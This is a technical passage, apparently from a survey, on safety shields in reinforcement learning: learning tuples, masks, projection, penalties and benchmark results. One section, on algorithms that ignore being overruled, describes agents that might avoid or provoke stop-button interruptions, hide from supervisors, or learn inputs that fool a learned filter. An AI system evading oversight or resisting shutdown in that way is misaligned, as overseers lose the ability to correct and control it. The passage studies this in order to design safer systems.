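Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four learning tuples. The naive tuple stores the proposed action with the reward that followed. The adaption penalty tuple does the same but subtracts a penalty from the reward at each intervention. The safe action tuple stores the executed action. The fourth option, "both", stores a safe action tuple and an adaption penalty tuple after each intervention.

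The table shows what each does in the original three-action example, where the shield replaces $c$ with $b$. All estimates start at 0, the penalty is 1, and the agent always proposes the action with the highest estimate.

| Learning tuple | Stored after an intervention | What the shield must report | Final estimate for $c$ | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | $c$ with −2 | Nothing | −2 | −1 |
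| Adaption penalty | $c$ with −3 | That it intervened | −3 | −1 |
| Safe action | $b$ with −2 | The executed action | 0 | −2 |
| Both | $c$ with −3, $b$ with −2 | The executed action | −3 | −1 |

Under the naive tuple, the estimate for $c$ falls to −2 once the agent has tried it often enough, so the agent prefers $a$, whose estimate is −1. A shield wrapped around the environment produces this tuple by default, because the agent's code stores the action it sent. The wrapper can also apply the penalty on its own by subtracting it from the reward before passing the reward on.

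The safe action tuple fails here, although every record it stores is true, since executing $b$ did earn −2. No record is about $c$, so its estimate stays at 0, above those of $a$ and $b$. In every episode, the agent proposes $c$ and the shield executes $b$. Random exploration doesn't help, since exploring $c$ produces another record about $b$. If the agent explores in 10 percent of episodes, its average return is −1.97.

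Positive rewards can hide the mistake, as they can with an unrestricted Q-learning target. If $a$ earned 2 and $b$ earned 1, an estimate of 0 would put $c$ last and the agent would learn to choose $a$. In a project with mostly negative rewards, a builder should watch the intervention rate. If it stays high after the estimates for executed actions have settled, the agent may keep choosing an action it never gets to evaluate.

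Storing both tuples fixes this and speeds up learning slightly. Suppose each update replaces the old estimate entirely and the agent tries $c$ first, then $b$. With the naive tuple, the agent needs one episode to learn about $c$ and another to learn about $b$ before it tries $a$. With both tuples, it corrects both estimates in the first episode and tries $a$ in the second.

Ranking corrects the agent's behaviour but not its estimates. The update for an earlier decision that leads to this state would still use the estimate of 0 for $c$ in its target. To train on safe action tuples alone, the builder has to restrict the target to allowed actions, as under a preemptive shield.

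### Why policy gradients suffer more

Krasowski and colleagues recommend safe action tuples only for off-policy algorithms, such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions that their current policy did not choose. Policy gradient methods such as PPO are on-policy, so they assume that the current policy produced the data.

The three-action example shows what happens when this assumption fails. With equal logits, the agent proposes each action with probability 1/3. Under the naive tuple, $c$ counts as an action that earns −2, and the average return is −5/3. The gradient for each logit is the action's probability times the difference between its reward and that average:

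$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\left(-1+\tfrac{5}{3}\right),\ \tfrac{1}{3}\left(-2+\tfrac{5}{3}\right),\ \tfrac{1}{3}\left(-2+\tfrac{5}{3}\right)\right) = \left(\tfrac{2}{9},\,-\tfrac{1}{9},\,-\tfrac{1}{9}\right)$$

This is the correct gradient for an agent behind this shield. It raises $a$ and lowers the other two equally. With safe action tuples, two thirds of the records concern $b$, although the policy chose $b$ only a third of the time. The result depends on whether the program subtracts a baseline, meaning an estimate of the state's value, from the reward:

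| Records | Baseline | Gradient for $a$ | Gradient for $b$ | Gradient for $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Any | 2/9 | −1/9 | −1/9 |
| Safe action | None | 2/9 | −7/9 | 5/9 |
| Safe action | −5/3 | 2/9 | −2/9 | 0 |

Without a baseline, the update raises $c$ more than it raises $a$. Each bad result for $b$ lowers $b$ and raises the other two, and $c$ never gets a bad result that would lower it. If training continues this way, the agent ends up always proposing $c$ and earning −2, as the Q-learning agent did.

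An exact baseline removes the upward push on $c$. The agent then learns to choose $a$, but $c$ loses probability only because $a$ gains it, so interventions become less frequent more slowly than they should. In practice, the baseline comes from a network that is still learning, and its errors move the logit of $c$ up or down arbitrarily.

PPO can introduce another error because it compares the new and old probabilities of the stored action. Suppose the policy gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and the program changes the stored action from $c$ to $b$ but keeps the old probability of $c$. The first ratio is then 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33, instead of 1. In tests by Krasowski and colleagues, safe action tuples clearly harmed PPO.

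A builder who wants to store executed actions can correct the gradient instead. The agent and the shield together execute $b$ with probability $\pi(b) + \pi(c)$. If the program differentiates the logarithm of this sum whenever the shield reports $b$, the average gradient is again (2/9, −1/9, −1/9). This correction requires the shield's replacement rule as well as the executed action. Gros and co-authors, cited by Krasowski and colleagues, argue for a correction of this kind when a shield projects actions, and find that Q-learning needs no change if it uses the naive tuple. Krasowski and colleagues add that theory on the subject is sparse, and that it is unclear whether a correction is necessary in practice or a penalty is enough.

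### What a penalty changes

In discrete problems, penalizing interventions doesn't change the best return, whatever the size of the penalty. An unsafe proposal is worth at most as much as the best allowed action, even before the penalty, and the agent can always avoid the penalty by proposing an allowed action itself.

A penalty for overwritten actions changes which policies are optimal. If the shield replaces $c$ with $a$, a naive agent has no reason to prefer $a$ to $c$. With any penalty above zero, only $a$ remains optimal. Krasowski and colleagues recommend the adaption penalty tuple where possible, and a constant penalty improved performance in their benchmark. They warn that other environments may need careful tuning, and that the method could fail altogether if the agent learns to avoid the penalty and neglects the task.

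This warning can hold even if the optimum is unchanged, because the agent still has to find it. Penalties can hinder that search in at least three ways.

Penalties can mask differences between safe actions. An action's advantage measures how much better it did than expected, and many PPO programs rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. For a uniform policy in the three-action example, the rescaled gap between $a$ and $b$ is 2.1 without a penalty. A penalty of 1 shrinks it to 1.2, and a penalty of 10 shrinks it to 0.2. With a penalty of 10, the agent learns to avoid $c$ in the first updates but learns almost nothing about choosing between $a$ and $b$.

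Penalizing the agent for overwritten actions can make good routes look worse than they are. For example, a robot's shortest route might run for ten steps along a ledge, where one of three actions is unsafe at each step. If the robot explores at random in 10 percent of steps, it proposes the unsafe action in one step out of 30. A penalty of 10 per overwritten action then lowers its return by 3.3 on average over the ten steps, so a detour whose return is 3 lower before penalties looks better. SARSA and PPO make this mistake because they evaluate the policy with its exploration included. Q-learning avoids it because it computes its targets as if the agent will take the best action at each later step.

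The remaining problem concerns neural networks, which may generalise a penalty to states where the action is harmless. Zabounidis and colleagues call a closely related effect valid action suppression. An example from the previous section is the action "descend" in Craftax, which unmasked agents had almost stopped choosing before they reached a staircase. Zabounidis and colleagues prove that the decline is exponential under two conditions. The action must be strictly worse than the best valid action in every state the agent visits, and the network's internal features in the new state must resemble those in the visited ones. After $T$ updates, the probability of such an action $x$ in a state $s^*$ the agent has not yet visited is at most

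$$\pi_T(x \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of actions and $K_T$ is the total suppression so far. Each update adds to $K_T$ in proportion to the learning rate, how much worse than average the action is, and how similar the features are. The observed fall from 1 in 43 to 1 in 10,000 corresponds to a $K_T$ of about 5.4.

In theory, an entropy bonus limits how far an action's probability can fall. The guaranteed minimum is $\exp(-r_{\max}/(\beta(1-\gamma)))$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\beta$ the weight of the bonus and $\gamma$ the discount factor. With $r_{\max} = 1$, $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this minimum is $e^{-10{,}000}$, which is too small to help in practice. In the Craftax runs, the probability of "descend" on a staircase stayed below 1 in 100 for more than 100 million frames. It recovered only once the agents reached staircases often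 enough to relearn the action's value.

Zabounidis and colleagues studied agents that could choose invalid actions without a shield overwriting them, and their proof assumes that the network's features stay fixed during training. The mechanism should still carry over to post-posed shields. For a uniform policy in the three-action example, $c$ is worse than average by 1/3 under the naive tuple and by 1 with a penalty of 1, so the formula suggests that suppression would start out three times as fast with the penalty. If the shield substitutes the best allowed action without a penalty, $c$ is no worse than the best action, and the first condition fails.

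Suppression can't explain every bad result with penalties. In a 15-by-9 grid world, Alshiekh and colleagues found that a shielded agent learned the best path only when it ranked three actions and received no penalty. The others settled for worse paths. All of these agents kept their estimates in a table, so an update in one state did not change the estimates for other states. The paper does not explain why the penalised agents fell short, but the result is a reason to try training without a penalty first. A builder who does add a penalty can start small, since any positive penalty breaks ties.

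### Algorithms that ignore being overruled

The choice of tuple also determines whether the agent adapts to the shield. Langlois and Everitt study this question using the modified-action Markov decision process. This model adds one function to the usual definition, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which is the probability that the environment receives action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. The function can describe a shield, a human supervisor, exploration noise or a damaged motor. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws their diagram of the model to show that the agent observes the state, but not the modification, before it decides.

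Langlois and Everitt then ask what different algorithms learn when their updates use executed actions. The two-step problem from the previous section shows the differences. The agent can stop with a reward of −1.5, or take a reward of −1 and enter the state with $a$, $b$ and $c$. The discount factor is 0.9, the estimates for $a$ and $b$ are correct, and the estimate for $c$ is still 0. The shield again replaces $c$ with $b$.

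| Algorithm | Value it uses for the second state | Value of entering | Choice | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0, the highest estimate | −1.0 | Enter | −2.8 |
| SARSA with the proposed next action | 0, the estimate for $c$ | −1.0 | Enter | −2.8 |
| SARSA with the executed next action | −2, the estimate for $b$ | −2.8 | Stop | −1.5 |
| Direct search over policies | None, it compares total returns | −1.9 at best | Stop | −1.5 |

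In the first row, Q-learning plans as if it could execute $c$, consistent with the earlier result. Langlois and Everitt prove that the same holds for SARSA with the proposed next action. Direct search methods, such as evolution strategies and genetic algorithms, find the best policy for the environment with the shield in place. SARSA with the executed next action evaluates its current policy correctly, but its equations don't always have a solution, so it may never converge.

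An earlier experiment by Leike and co-authors suggested that off-policy algorithms ignore modifications to their actions, while on-policy algorithms adapt to them. The second row is a counterexample, since this form of SARSA is on-policy but ignores the shield.

Sometimes the designer wants the agent to ignore an override. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) consider a human operator who occasionally presses a stop button. An agent that learns from these interruptions might try to prevent them or bring them about. They define an agent as safely interruptible if it learns to do neither, and prove that Q-learning already has this property and that SARSA has it after a small change. In Langlois and Everitt's description of the setting, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy with another, so the agent can still learn what its own actions do when nobody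 interferes.

Because the shield overrules $c$ every time, an agent that ignores the shield plans with a value for $c$ that experience will never correct. As long as the shield is permanent, the agent should treat it as part of its environment, which the naive tuple achieves even with Q-learning.

An agent that adapts to an override also has a reason to evade it. Langlois and Everitt note that the agent may steer towards states where the override is weaker, for instance by hiding from a supervisor, or shape its proposals so that they pass the check. They cite work by Saunders and co-authors in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter. A shield computed from a correct model and correct observations leaves no gap to exploit, but if the shield relies on a camera or a learned classifier, the agent may discover that some unsafe actions get through and earn more reward.

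If a system has both a permanent shield and a human operator with a stop button, it needs to label each override with its source, because a Q-learning agent should record the two kinds differently. When the shield intervenes, the agent should store the action it proposed, so that it learns to work within the shield's limits. When the operator intervenes, the agent should store the action the operator had the system execute, so that it has no reason to avoid the button.

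## Continuous actions

If the car can only brake, keep its speed or accelerate, a shield can check each action in turn. An accelerator pedal has infinitely many positions, so a shield cannot list the allowed ones. A preemptive shield needs a description of the whole safe set, such as an interval or a polygon, from which the agent can choose, while a post-posed shield only needs one safe point to replace each unsafe proposal. The builder could limit the pedal to a few fixed settings that a shield can list, but *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) warns that this might prevent the agent from learning the best policy.

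### Rescaling the agent's range

Suppose the car is again 70 metres from the cliff at 20 metres per second, and can now choose any acceleration $a$ between −5 and 5 metres per second per second. One second later it has $50 - a/2$ metres left and a speed of $20 + a$. It can still stop in time if

$$\frac{(20 + a)^2}{10} \le 50 - \frac{a}{2}$$

This holds for $a$ up to about 2.1, so the safe set is the interval from −5 to 2.1.

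Krasowski and colleagues propose to stretch or squeeze the agent's full range until it fits the safe one. If the agent's range runs from $l$ to $u$ and the safe range from $l_s$ to $u_s$, the executed action is

$$\tilde{a} = l_s + (a - l)\,\frac{u_s - l_s}{u - l}$$

With several action dimensions, the formula applies to each one separately. For the car it gives:

| Agent's output | Executed at 70 metres (safe range −5 to 2.1) | Executed at 50 metres (safe range −5 to −2.4) |
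|---|---|---|
| −5 | −5.00 | −5.00 |
| 0 | −1.45 | −3.70 |
| 2 | −0.03 | −3.18 |
| 5 | 2.10 | −2.40 |

Every output now leads to a safe action, and the agent can reach every safe action. But an output of 0 now means "the middle of the safe range" instead of "keep speed", and the agent has to learn where that middle is in each state. The formula also changes outputs that were already safe, so the executed action differs from the agent's output at almost every step. Krasowski and colleagues therefore advise against storing the executed action in the learning tuple.

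For this method, Krasowski and colleagues require the safe set and the full action space to be boxes with the same centre, although the formula also works without a common centre, as in the table. Meeting the common-centre requirement would shrink the car's safe range at 70 metres to between −2.1 and 2.1, which rules out hard braking. At 50 metres no range centred on 0 is safe, so the agent would have no action left.

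The other limit is the box shape, which fits badly when the safety of one action dimension depends on another. For example, if a drone has two propellers with thrusts on a scale from −1 to 1, and a state is safe only if the thrusts differ by at most 0.2, the safe set is a narrow diagonal strip. The largest box inside it is a square with sides of 0.2, which covers about 5 percent of the strip. Stolz and colleagues met this problem on a simulated two-propeller drone, where the computation of a safe box often had no solution.

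### Masks for other shapes

To handle safe sets other than boxes, Stolz and colleagues developed three masks for convex sets, which contain the line segment between any two of their points.

The ray mask pulls each action towards the centre $c$ of the safe set:

$$\tilde{a} = c + \frac{\lambda_{\text{safe}}}{\lambda_{\text{all}}}\,(a - c)$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{all}}$ are the distances from $c$, in the direction of $a$, to the edge of the safe set and to the edge of the full action space. At 70 metres, the centre $c$ for the car is −1.45. Outputs below $c$ are unchanged because the two edges coincide on that side. For outputs above $c$, the distance from $c$ is multiplied by 0.55, so an output of 0 becomes −0.65.

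Stolz and colleagues prove that this mask leaves the policy gradient for the agent's own output unchanged. PPO therefore works the same whether the mask is inside the policy or in a wrapper around the environment. The wrapper lets the agent choose from the whole safe set, although in code it would look like a post-posed shield.

The mask needs the centre of the safe set, which can take a lot of computation to find. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two approximations. One expands a simple shape inside the safe set and uses the shape's centre. The other draws a line from a boundary point across the set, at a right angle to the boundary, and uses the midpoint of the segment inside the set.

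The generator mask works for zonotopes, which are convex shapes built from a centre $c$ and a matrix $G$ whose columns are direction vectors called generators. The agent chooses how far to go along each generator, as a vector $\beta$ with entries between −1 and 1, and the mask computes

$$\tilde{a} = c + G\beta$$

For the drone's strip, the generators (0.9, 0.9) and (0.1, −0.1) give a parallelogram that covers about 95 percent of the safe set. The agent's first number sets the common thrust, and its second sets the difference between the propellers. The number of generators must be the same in every state because a network has a fixed number of outputs. If there are more generators than action dimensions, several values of $\beta$ give the same action, and the policy gradient needs a corrected formula. PPO usually draws its outputs from a normal distribution, which is unbounded, so the program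 must also clip each entry of $\beta$ to between −1 and 1 to keep the action in the safe set.

The distributional mask is the closest relative of discrete masking. It sets the policy's probability density to zero outside the safe set and rescales the rest:

$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int_{\text{safe}} \pi(b \mid s)\, db$$

For most shapes of the safe set, there is no formula for $Z$ and no direct way to sample from $\pi'$. Stolz and colleagues sample with a random walk inside the set, and the length of the walk grows with the cube of the number of action dimensions. They also treat $Z$ as a constant when they compute the gradient, although $Z$ depends on the policy.

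They tested the masks with PPO on four tasks, using ten random seeds for each. In the "seeker" task, a point has to reach a goal behind an obstacle. Two tasks involve stabilising a drone, and in the fourth a simulated walker must keep the combined power of its joints below a limit. The replacement agent gets a random safe action whenever it proposes an unsafe one. The table gives the mean return after training:

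| | Seeker | 2D drone | 3D drone | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of actions that are safe | 70% | 28% | 25% | 8% |
| Ordinary PPO | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not run |

The masks did much better than replacement on the seeker and walker tasks and about equally well on the two drone tasks. Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking works better when the share of safe actions is not too small. This fits the seeker and drone tasks but not the walker, which has the smallest share and the largest gap. The walker results also varied a lot, with standard deviations of 993 for the ray mask and 703 for the generator mask.

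The distributional mask in its original form is too slow for larger problems. On the walker, which has six action dimensions, it took about 170 times as long as ordinary PPO. The generator mask took 1.6 times as long, the ray mask 2.7 times and replacement 2.5 times.

Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025) try to repair this in a follow-up paper, *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*. They argue that treating $Z$ as a constant severely degrades learning. In the car example, suppose the policy is a normal distribution with mean 3.1 and standard deviation 1. Only 16 percent of it lies below 2.1, and actions drawn from that part average about 1.6. If every safe action earned a reward of 1, no change to the policy could improve the reward, so the correct gradient for the mean averages zero. With $Z$ held constant, the gradient averages −1.5.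 This is the continuous version of the error in naive masking, and an exact baseline would cancel it in this example too.

If the safe set is a box and the policy treats each dimension independently, $Z$ has an exact formula. For other convex sets, Stolz and colleagues compute it for a box inside the set and a box around the set, then take a weighted average, with a weight of 3/4 on the inner box in two dimensions. This approximation affects only the learning update, because the agent still samples from the true safe set. To sample faster, the program first draws from the ordinary policy and rejects unsafe draws, switching to the random walk only after a fixed number of failures. They report significant improvements on three benchmarks when the estimates are accurate.

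The method also handles safe sets in several separate pieces, which the three earlier masks cannot. For example, a robot heading straight for a pillar can safely steer left or right but not go straight on. The builder can approximate such a set with separate boxes, which must lie inside the set for the shield to remain safe.

During evaluation, a truncated policy usually executes its most likely action. This is the mean if the mean is safe, and otherwise the safe action nearest to it, with distance measured in standard deviations, so masking has the same effect as projecting the mean onto the set of safe actions.

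### Projecting onto the nearest safe action

Projection is the usual post-posed method for continuous actions. The shield executes a safe proposal unchanged and otherwise solves an optimisation problem:

$$\tilde{a} = \arg\min_{a'} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert a' - a \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad k(s, a') \le 0$$

The function $k$ encodes the safety constraints. The solver has to find only one point that satisfies them, so the shield never needs a centre, a set of generators or a way to sample from the set. The constraints commonly come from one of these sources:

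| Source | Condition on the action | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | A function $h$ measures the safety margin, and the action must not let the margin shrink too fast | Finding $h$, especially when obstacles move |
| Predictive control | The action must be the first step of a safe plan that ends in a set where a known controller can keep the system | Solving for the whole plan at every time step |
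| Invariant set | Every possible next state must lie in a set that the system never has to leave | Computing the set in advance |

An invariant set serves as the winning region $W$. For a robot that controls its own speed, the barrier function could be the distance to a wall. If that distance may shrink by at most half its current value per second, the robot may approach at 2 metres per second from 4 metres away and at 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away. With predictive control, the solver sometimes finds no plan. The shield then follows the rest of the previous plan, as Krasowski and colleagues describe, until the system reaches the final set or the solver succeeds again.

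Projection changes an action as little as possible, but it concentrates the executed actions on the boundary of the safe set. Suppose an untrained agent in the car at 70 metres proposes accelerations uniformly between −5 and 5:

```
            -5                          2.1         5
Proposed     |---------------------------|-----------|
                     71 percent           29 percent

Executed     |---------------------------#
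                     71 percent           29 percent,

all at 2.1
```

The agent executes 2.1 in 29 percent of cases. Under the rescaling formula, the executed actions would spread evenly over the safe range, so the agent would almost never execute exactly 2.1. Krasowski and colleagues note that with projection, the agent therefore explores the boundary far more than the interior. For the car, an error in the model also does the most harm at the boundary, because an acceleration of 2.1 leaves about 10 centimetres to spare and forces the car to brake almost fully from then on.

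### In the environment or in the policy

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways for the learning algorithm to account for projection. The algorithm can treat the projection as part of an unknown environment and learn about the proposed action, as with the naive learning tuple. Or it can treat the projection as the last layer of the policy, learn about the executed action, and compute how changing the proposed action would change the executed one. The shield is post-posed in both cases and executes the same actions given the same policy parameters, so the best possible return is the same.

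For one family of algorithms, the learning updates are also identical. Actor-critic methods train two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates returns. In A2C, an actor-critic method with a random policy, the critic estimates the value of states only. An action is evaluated from the rewards and states that followed it, which do not depend on which action the program recorded. The policy version would in principle need the probability of the executed action, which has no ordinary density at the boundary, where the projection concentrates probability. But Gros and co-authors showed earlier that the probability of the proposed action gives a correct gradient. Both versions therefore compute the same updates, and if they start from the same parameters, they stay the same throughout training. The proof does not cover PPO, whose clipping adds a further step.

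### Action aliasing

The two versions differ for deterministic policies, which output one action per state. TD3, a widely used algorithm for learning such policies, trains a critic to estimate the value of taking an action in a given state. It then uses the critic's gradient to adjust the actor towards actions with higher estimated value.

The projection interferes with this slope. If the car's actor proposes 3, 4 or 5, the shield executes 2.1, so all three proposals have the same outcome. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. With more dimensions, it affects all proposals on a line drawn outward from a boundary point at a right angle to the boundary. If the safe set is the square from −1 to 1 in both dimensions, the proposals (2, 0.5) and (3, 0.5) both become (1, 0.5). The effect is greater at the corner (1, 1), because every proposal with both coordinates above 1 is projected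 there.

Suppose the value of an executed acceleration is $-\tilde{a}^2$, so the car should keep its speed, and the actor currently proposes 4. In the environment version, an exact critic assigns the same value, −4.41, to every proposal from 2.1 upwards. Its slope at 4 is therefore zero, and the actor does not move. In the policy version, the critic covers only safe actions and has a useful slope of −4.2 at the boundary. The program then multiplies that slope by the sensitivity of the projection, which is how much the executed action of 2.1 changes when the proposal of 4 changes slightly. This sensitivity is zero, so the actor does not move either.

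A flat region in the critic and a zero in the projection's sensitivity can both leave the actor with no slope to follow, but only the second problem is inevitable. The critic is a neural network fitted to samples, so it rarely reproduces a perfectly flat region with a sharp edge, and its errors may leave some slope. The projection's sensitivity is calculated exactly, so its zeros remain however long the agent trains. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expect aliasing to do more damage in the policy version.

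### Penalties that grow with distance

The usual remedy in the environment version is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the distance between the proposed and the executed action:

$$r' = r - w\,\lVert a - \tilde{a} \rVert^2$$

With a weight $w$ of 1, the car's actor gets a slope of −3.8 at a proposal of 4, which pushes the proposal back towards the safe range. A constant penalty for each intervention would lower the value of 3, 4 and 5 by the same amount, so an exact critic would still be flat between them. Markgraf and colleagues cite a study in which penalties that grow with the size of the change often worked better than constant penalties or none. They also cite experiments on real drones that confirmed this.

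In the policy version, adding a penalty to the reward doesn't help, because the program would still multiply its effect by a sensitivity of zero. One existing remedy adds the squared distance directly to the actor's training objective for each sample. This moves the proposal to the edge of the safe set but not inside, and it ignores interventions later in the run. Markgraf and colleagues propose a penalty critic, a second network that estimates the total of future distance penalties for a proposed action. The actor's training signal from the ordinary critic passes through the projection, while the signal from the penalty critic bypasses it.

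In their illustration, the penalty critic moves the policy into the interior of the safe set. For the car, though, the slope of an exact penalty critic would shrink to zero as the proposal approaches 2.1 from above, as it does with the simpler remedy. Moving further into the interior probably depends on the network smoothing the edge.

### Tests on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues tested TD3 and A2C on balancing a pendulum, stabilising a drone, steering a point around three obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They trained each agent seven times and tried four penalty weights, from 0.1 to 2. The table gives TD3's mean test returns, with the best weight for each remedy:

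| Version | Pendulum | Drone | Seeker | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | −11.5 | −49.4 | −34.2 | −16.1 |
| Environment, distance penalty | −13.2 | −42.8 | −32.7 | −18.7 |
| Policy | −10.5 | −66.3 | −51.3 | −26.5 |
| Policy, distance in the objective | −8.1 | −49.3 | −26.1 | −13.6 |
| Policy, penalty critic | −7.5 | −44.3 | −31.0 | −12.6 |
| Computing time of the plain policy version, relative to the environment version | 6.0 | 12.0 | 3.6 | 12.3 |

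Without a remedy, the policy version did clearly worse on three tasks, partly because some training runs failed to converge. This fits the prediction about aliasing. With a remedy, it matched or beat the penalised environment version on every task. The comparison favours all the remedies because each was reported at its best weight, while the plain versions had only one attempt. Returns also vary widely between test runs.

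The distance penalty was less reliable in the environment version. It lowered TD3's mean return on the pendulum and building tasks at every weight; on the pendulum, a weight of 2 lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5. On the drone task the penalty helped, and it cut the average number of interventions from 194 to 46. Without the penalty, the drone agent had evidently learned to leave most of its control to the shield.

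For A2C, the two plain versions gave identical results, as the proof requires. The best penalty raised the mean return from −177 to −25 on the pendulum and from −66 to −50 on the drone. On the seeker task, every penalty weight worsened the results. With a weight of 2, the return fell from −19 to −56 and interventions rose from 57 to 100. The best route in that task runs close to the obstacles, so penalties can make it look worse than it is, as with the robot on the ledge. The detailed A2C figures for the building task may be unreliable, because those for the distance remedy are identical to TD3's, which looks like a copying error, and the two penalty methods that should agree differ slightly.

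The policy version took between 3 and 12 times as long to train because the program differentiates through the optimisation problem at every update. The slowdown was smallest on the seeker task, where the solver only checks whether a point lies in a set. On the other tasks, it checks whether a whole set of possible next states lies inside another set. A distance penalty in the environment version added no measurable time. Markgraf and colleagues consider the plain environment version a strong baseline, especially where a penalty is hard to tune, and recommend the improved policy versions where the extra return justifies the extra computation.

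### Proving that a safe action exists

Masks and projections both fail if the safe set is empty. The algorithm that computes $W$ rules this out for finite games, but it cannot enumerate infinitely many states, so a shield for continuous spaces needs another proof that the safe set is never empty.

If the builder can find an invariant set, every state in it has, by definition, an action that keeps the system inside. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) estimates such sets from data and offers projection as one way to apply them. Its shield assumes a non-empty set to start from. Within that set, every allowed action keeps the system inside with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$ per step. With $\epsilon$ at 1 percent, this guarantees only a 37 percent chance of staying inside for 100 steps.

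*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check before deployment that a shield's written rules can always be followed. The paper calls a shield proper if it can return a safe action for every observation and every state of its own memory. A program tests this by treating the observations as an opponent's moves and the actions as the shield's replies. For example, a robot can't stay 1 metre from the walls on both sides of a corridor 1.5 metres across, so the test would reject that pair of rules unless the builder can rule out narrow corridors. Once the rules pass, the shield replaces each unsafe action the agent proposes with the closest safe one.

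The rules may involve real numbers and several time steps. For example, a rule against returning to the same region within a set number of steps stops a robot from going in circles. In general, the test may never finish for such rules. Kim and colleagues prove that it always finishes if the current state and action fully determine the next values that the rules mention, which excludes random disturbances in those values. In a navigation task where the robot sees only its distance to nearby obstacles, an unshielded PPO agent still collided in 1.2 percent of runs after training. Kim and colleagues report that their shield made the agent safe without compromising its success rate.

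A proof that a safe action exists does not show that the rules are correct. Kim and colleagues illustrate their method with an agent on a line that moves from $x$ to $x + a$ and must never go below 0. Their deliberately simplified rule forbids steps below −1 whenever $x$ is less than 1. The agent can always obey this rule, so the proof succeeds. But from $x = 0.5$ the rule permits a step of −0.8, which takes the agent to −0.3. The rule $a \ge -x$ would prevent this and still leave a safe action in every permitted state, because the agent can always stand still.

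## Experiments that compare the placements

A preemptive and a post-posed shield that allow the same actions give the same safety guarantee and the same best possible return. Experiments can therefore only show differences in how fast an agent learns, how good a policy it reaches in the available time, and how often the shield intervenes. Attributing such a difference to the placement requires keeping everything else equal, which the best-known comparisons, published between 2017 and 2023, mostly did not do.

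### Shielded agents against unshielded ones

Alshiekh and colleagues introduced both placements, but they report no direct contest between them. Their experiments mainly compare shielded agents with unshielded ones in five environments:

| Environment | What the shield prevents | Placement | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 grid | Hitting a wall, or spending more than two steps in a row on a bomb | Post-posed, three ranked actions | Maximum reward, which an unshielded agent with large penalties never reached |
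| 15 × 9 grid | Hitting a wall or a moving opponent | Post-posed, one or three ranked actions | Best path in one of four variants |
| Simulated car | Hitting a wall | Not stated | Faster learning and no crashes, while the unshielded car still crashed at the end of training |
| Seaquest, a submarine video game | Running out of oxygen, or surfacing too early without divers | Post-posed | Same performance as without a shield, no violations |
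| Water tank | Overflow, running dry, switching the valve too often | Post-posed | Same optimal policy as without a shield, reached much sooner |

These results show that shields can keep an agent safe without slowing its learning. They provide almost no evidence about preemptive shields, because only the car experiment might have used one. The paper also presents its results as curves without stating how many training runs produced them.

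In the grids, part of the faster learning may come from extra updates. The agent with a ranking of three updated up to four estimates after an intervention, while an agent that learns only from the action it executes updates one. A comparison with an unshielded agent that made the same number of updates per step would have shown how much the shield itself contributed.

The 15 × 9 grid experiment comes closest to a test of placement, although Alshiekh and colleagues do not present it as one. The robot has four moves. When the agent ranks three of them, the shield always executes the agent's favourite allowed move, because if it rejects all three, the fourth must be the allowed one. A greedy agent behind a mask would choose the same move. When the agent ranks only one move and the shield rejects it, the shield chooses the replacement itself.

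As reported earlier, only the agent that ranked three moves without a penalty found the best path. This suggests that letting the agent's own preferences determine the replacement helps. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the agent that ranked three moves with a penalty had its replacements picked by the same rule and didn't find the best path.

### Masking, replacement and projection with one set of safe states

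Krasowski and colleagues ran the first benchmark that included all three methods. The two tasks were balancing a pendulum and holding a simulated quadrotor, which could move only in a vertical plane, at a fixed point despite random disturbances. All methods used the same invariant set of safe states. The benchmark covered five algorithms: PPO with continuous actions, PPO with discrete actions, DQN, TD3, and soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions. Each configuration ran with ten random seeds, for 60,000 training steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor.

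No shielded agent violated the safety specification. On the pendulum, most variants ended within a tenth of a point of each other, so the quadrotor is the more informative task. The table gives mean rewards after training for three of the algorithms. The best possible reward is 0, and the brackets show the share of steps at which a post-posed shield intervened.

| Method | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 |
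|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 |
| Masking | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| Random replacement | −0.39 (23%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.19 (12%) |
| Random replacement, penalty | −0.28 (10%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.21 (13%) |
| Failsafe replacement | −0.27 (27%) | −0.34 (41%) | −0.26 (5%) |
| Failsafe replacement, penalty | −0.31 (8%) | −0.19 (1%) | −0.20 (5%) |
| Projection | −0.31 (47%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 (26%) |
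| Projection, penalty | −0.33 (44%) | −0.24 (2%) | −0.22 (26%) |

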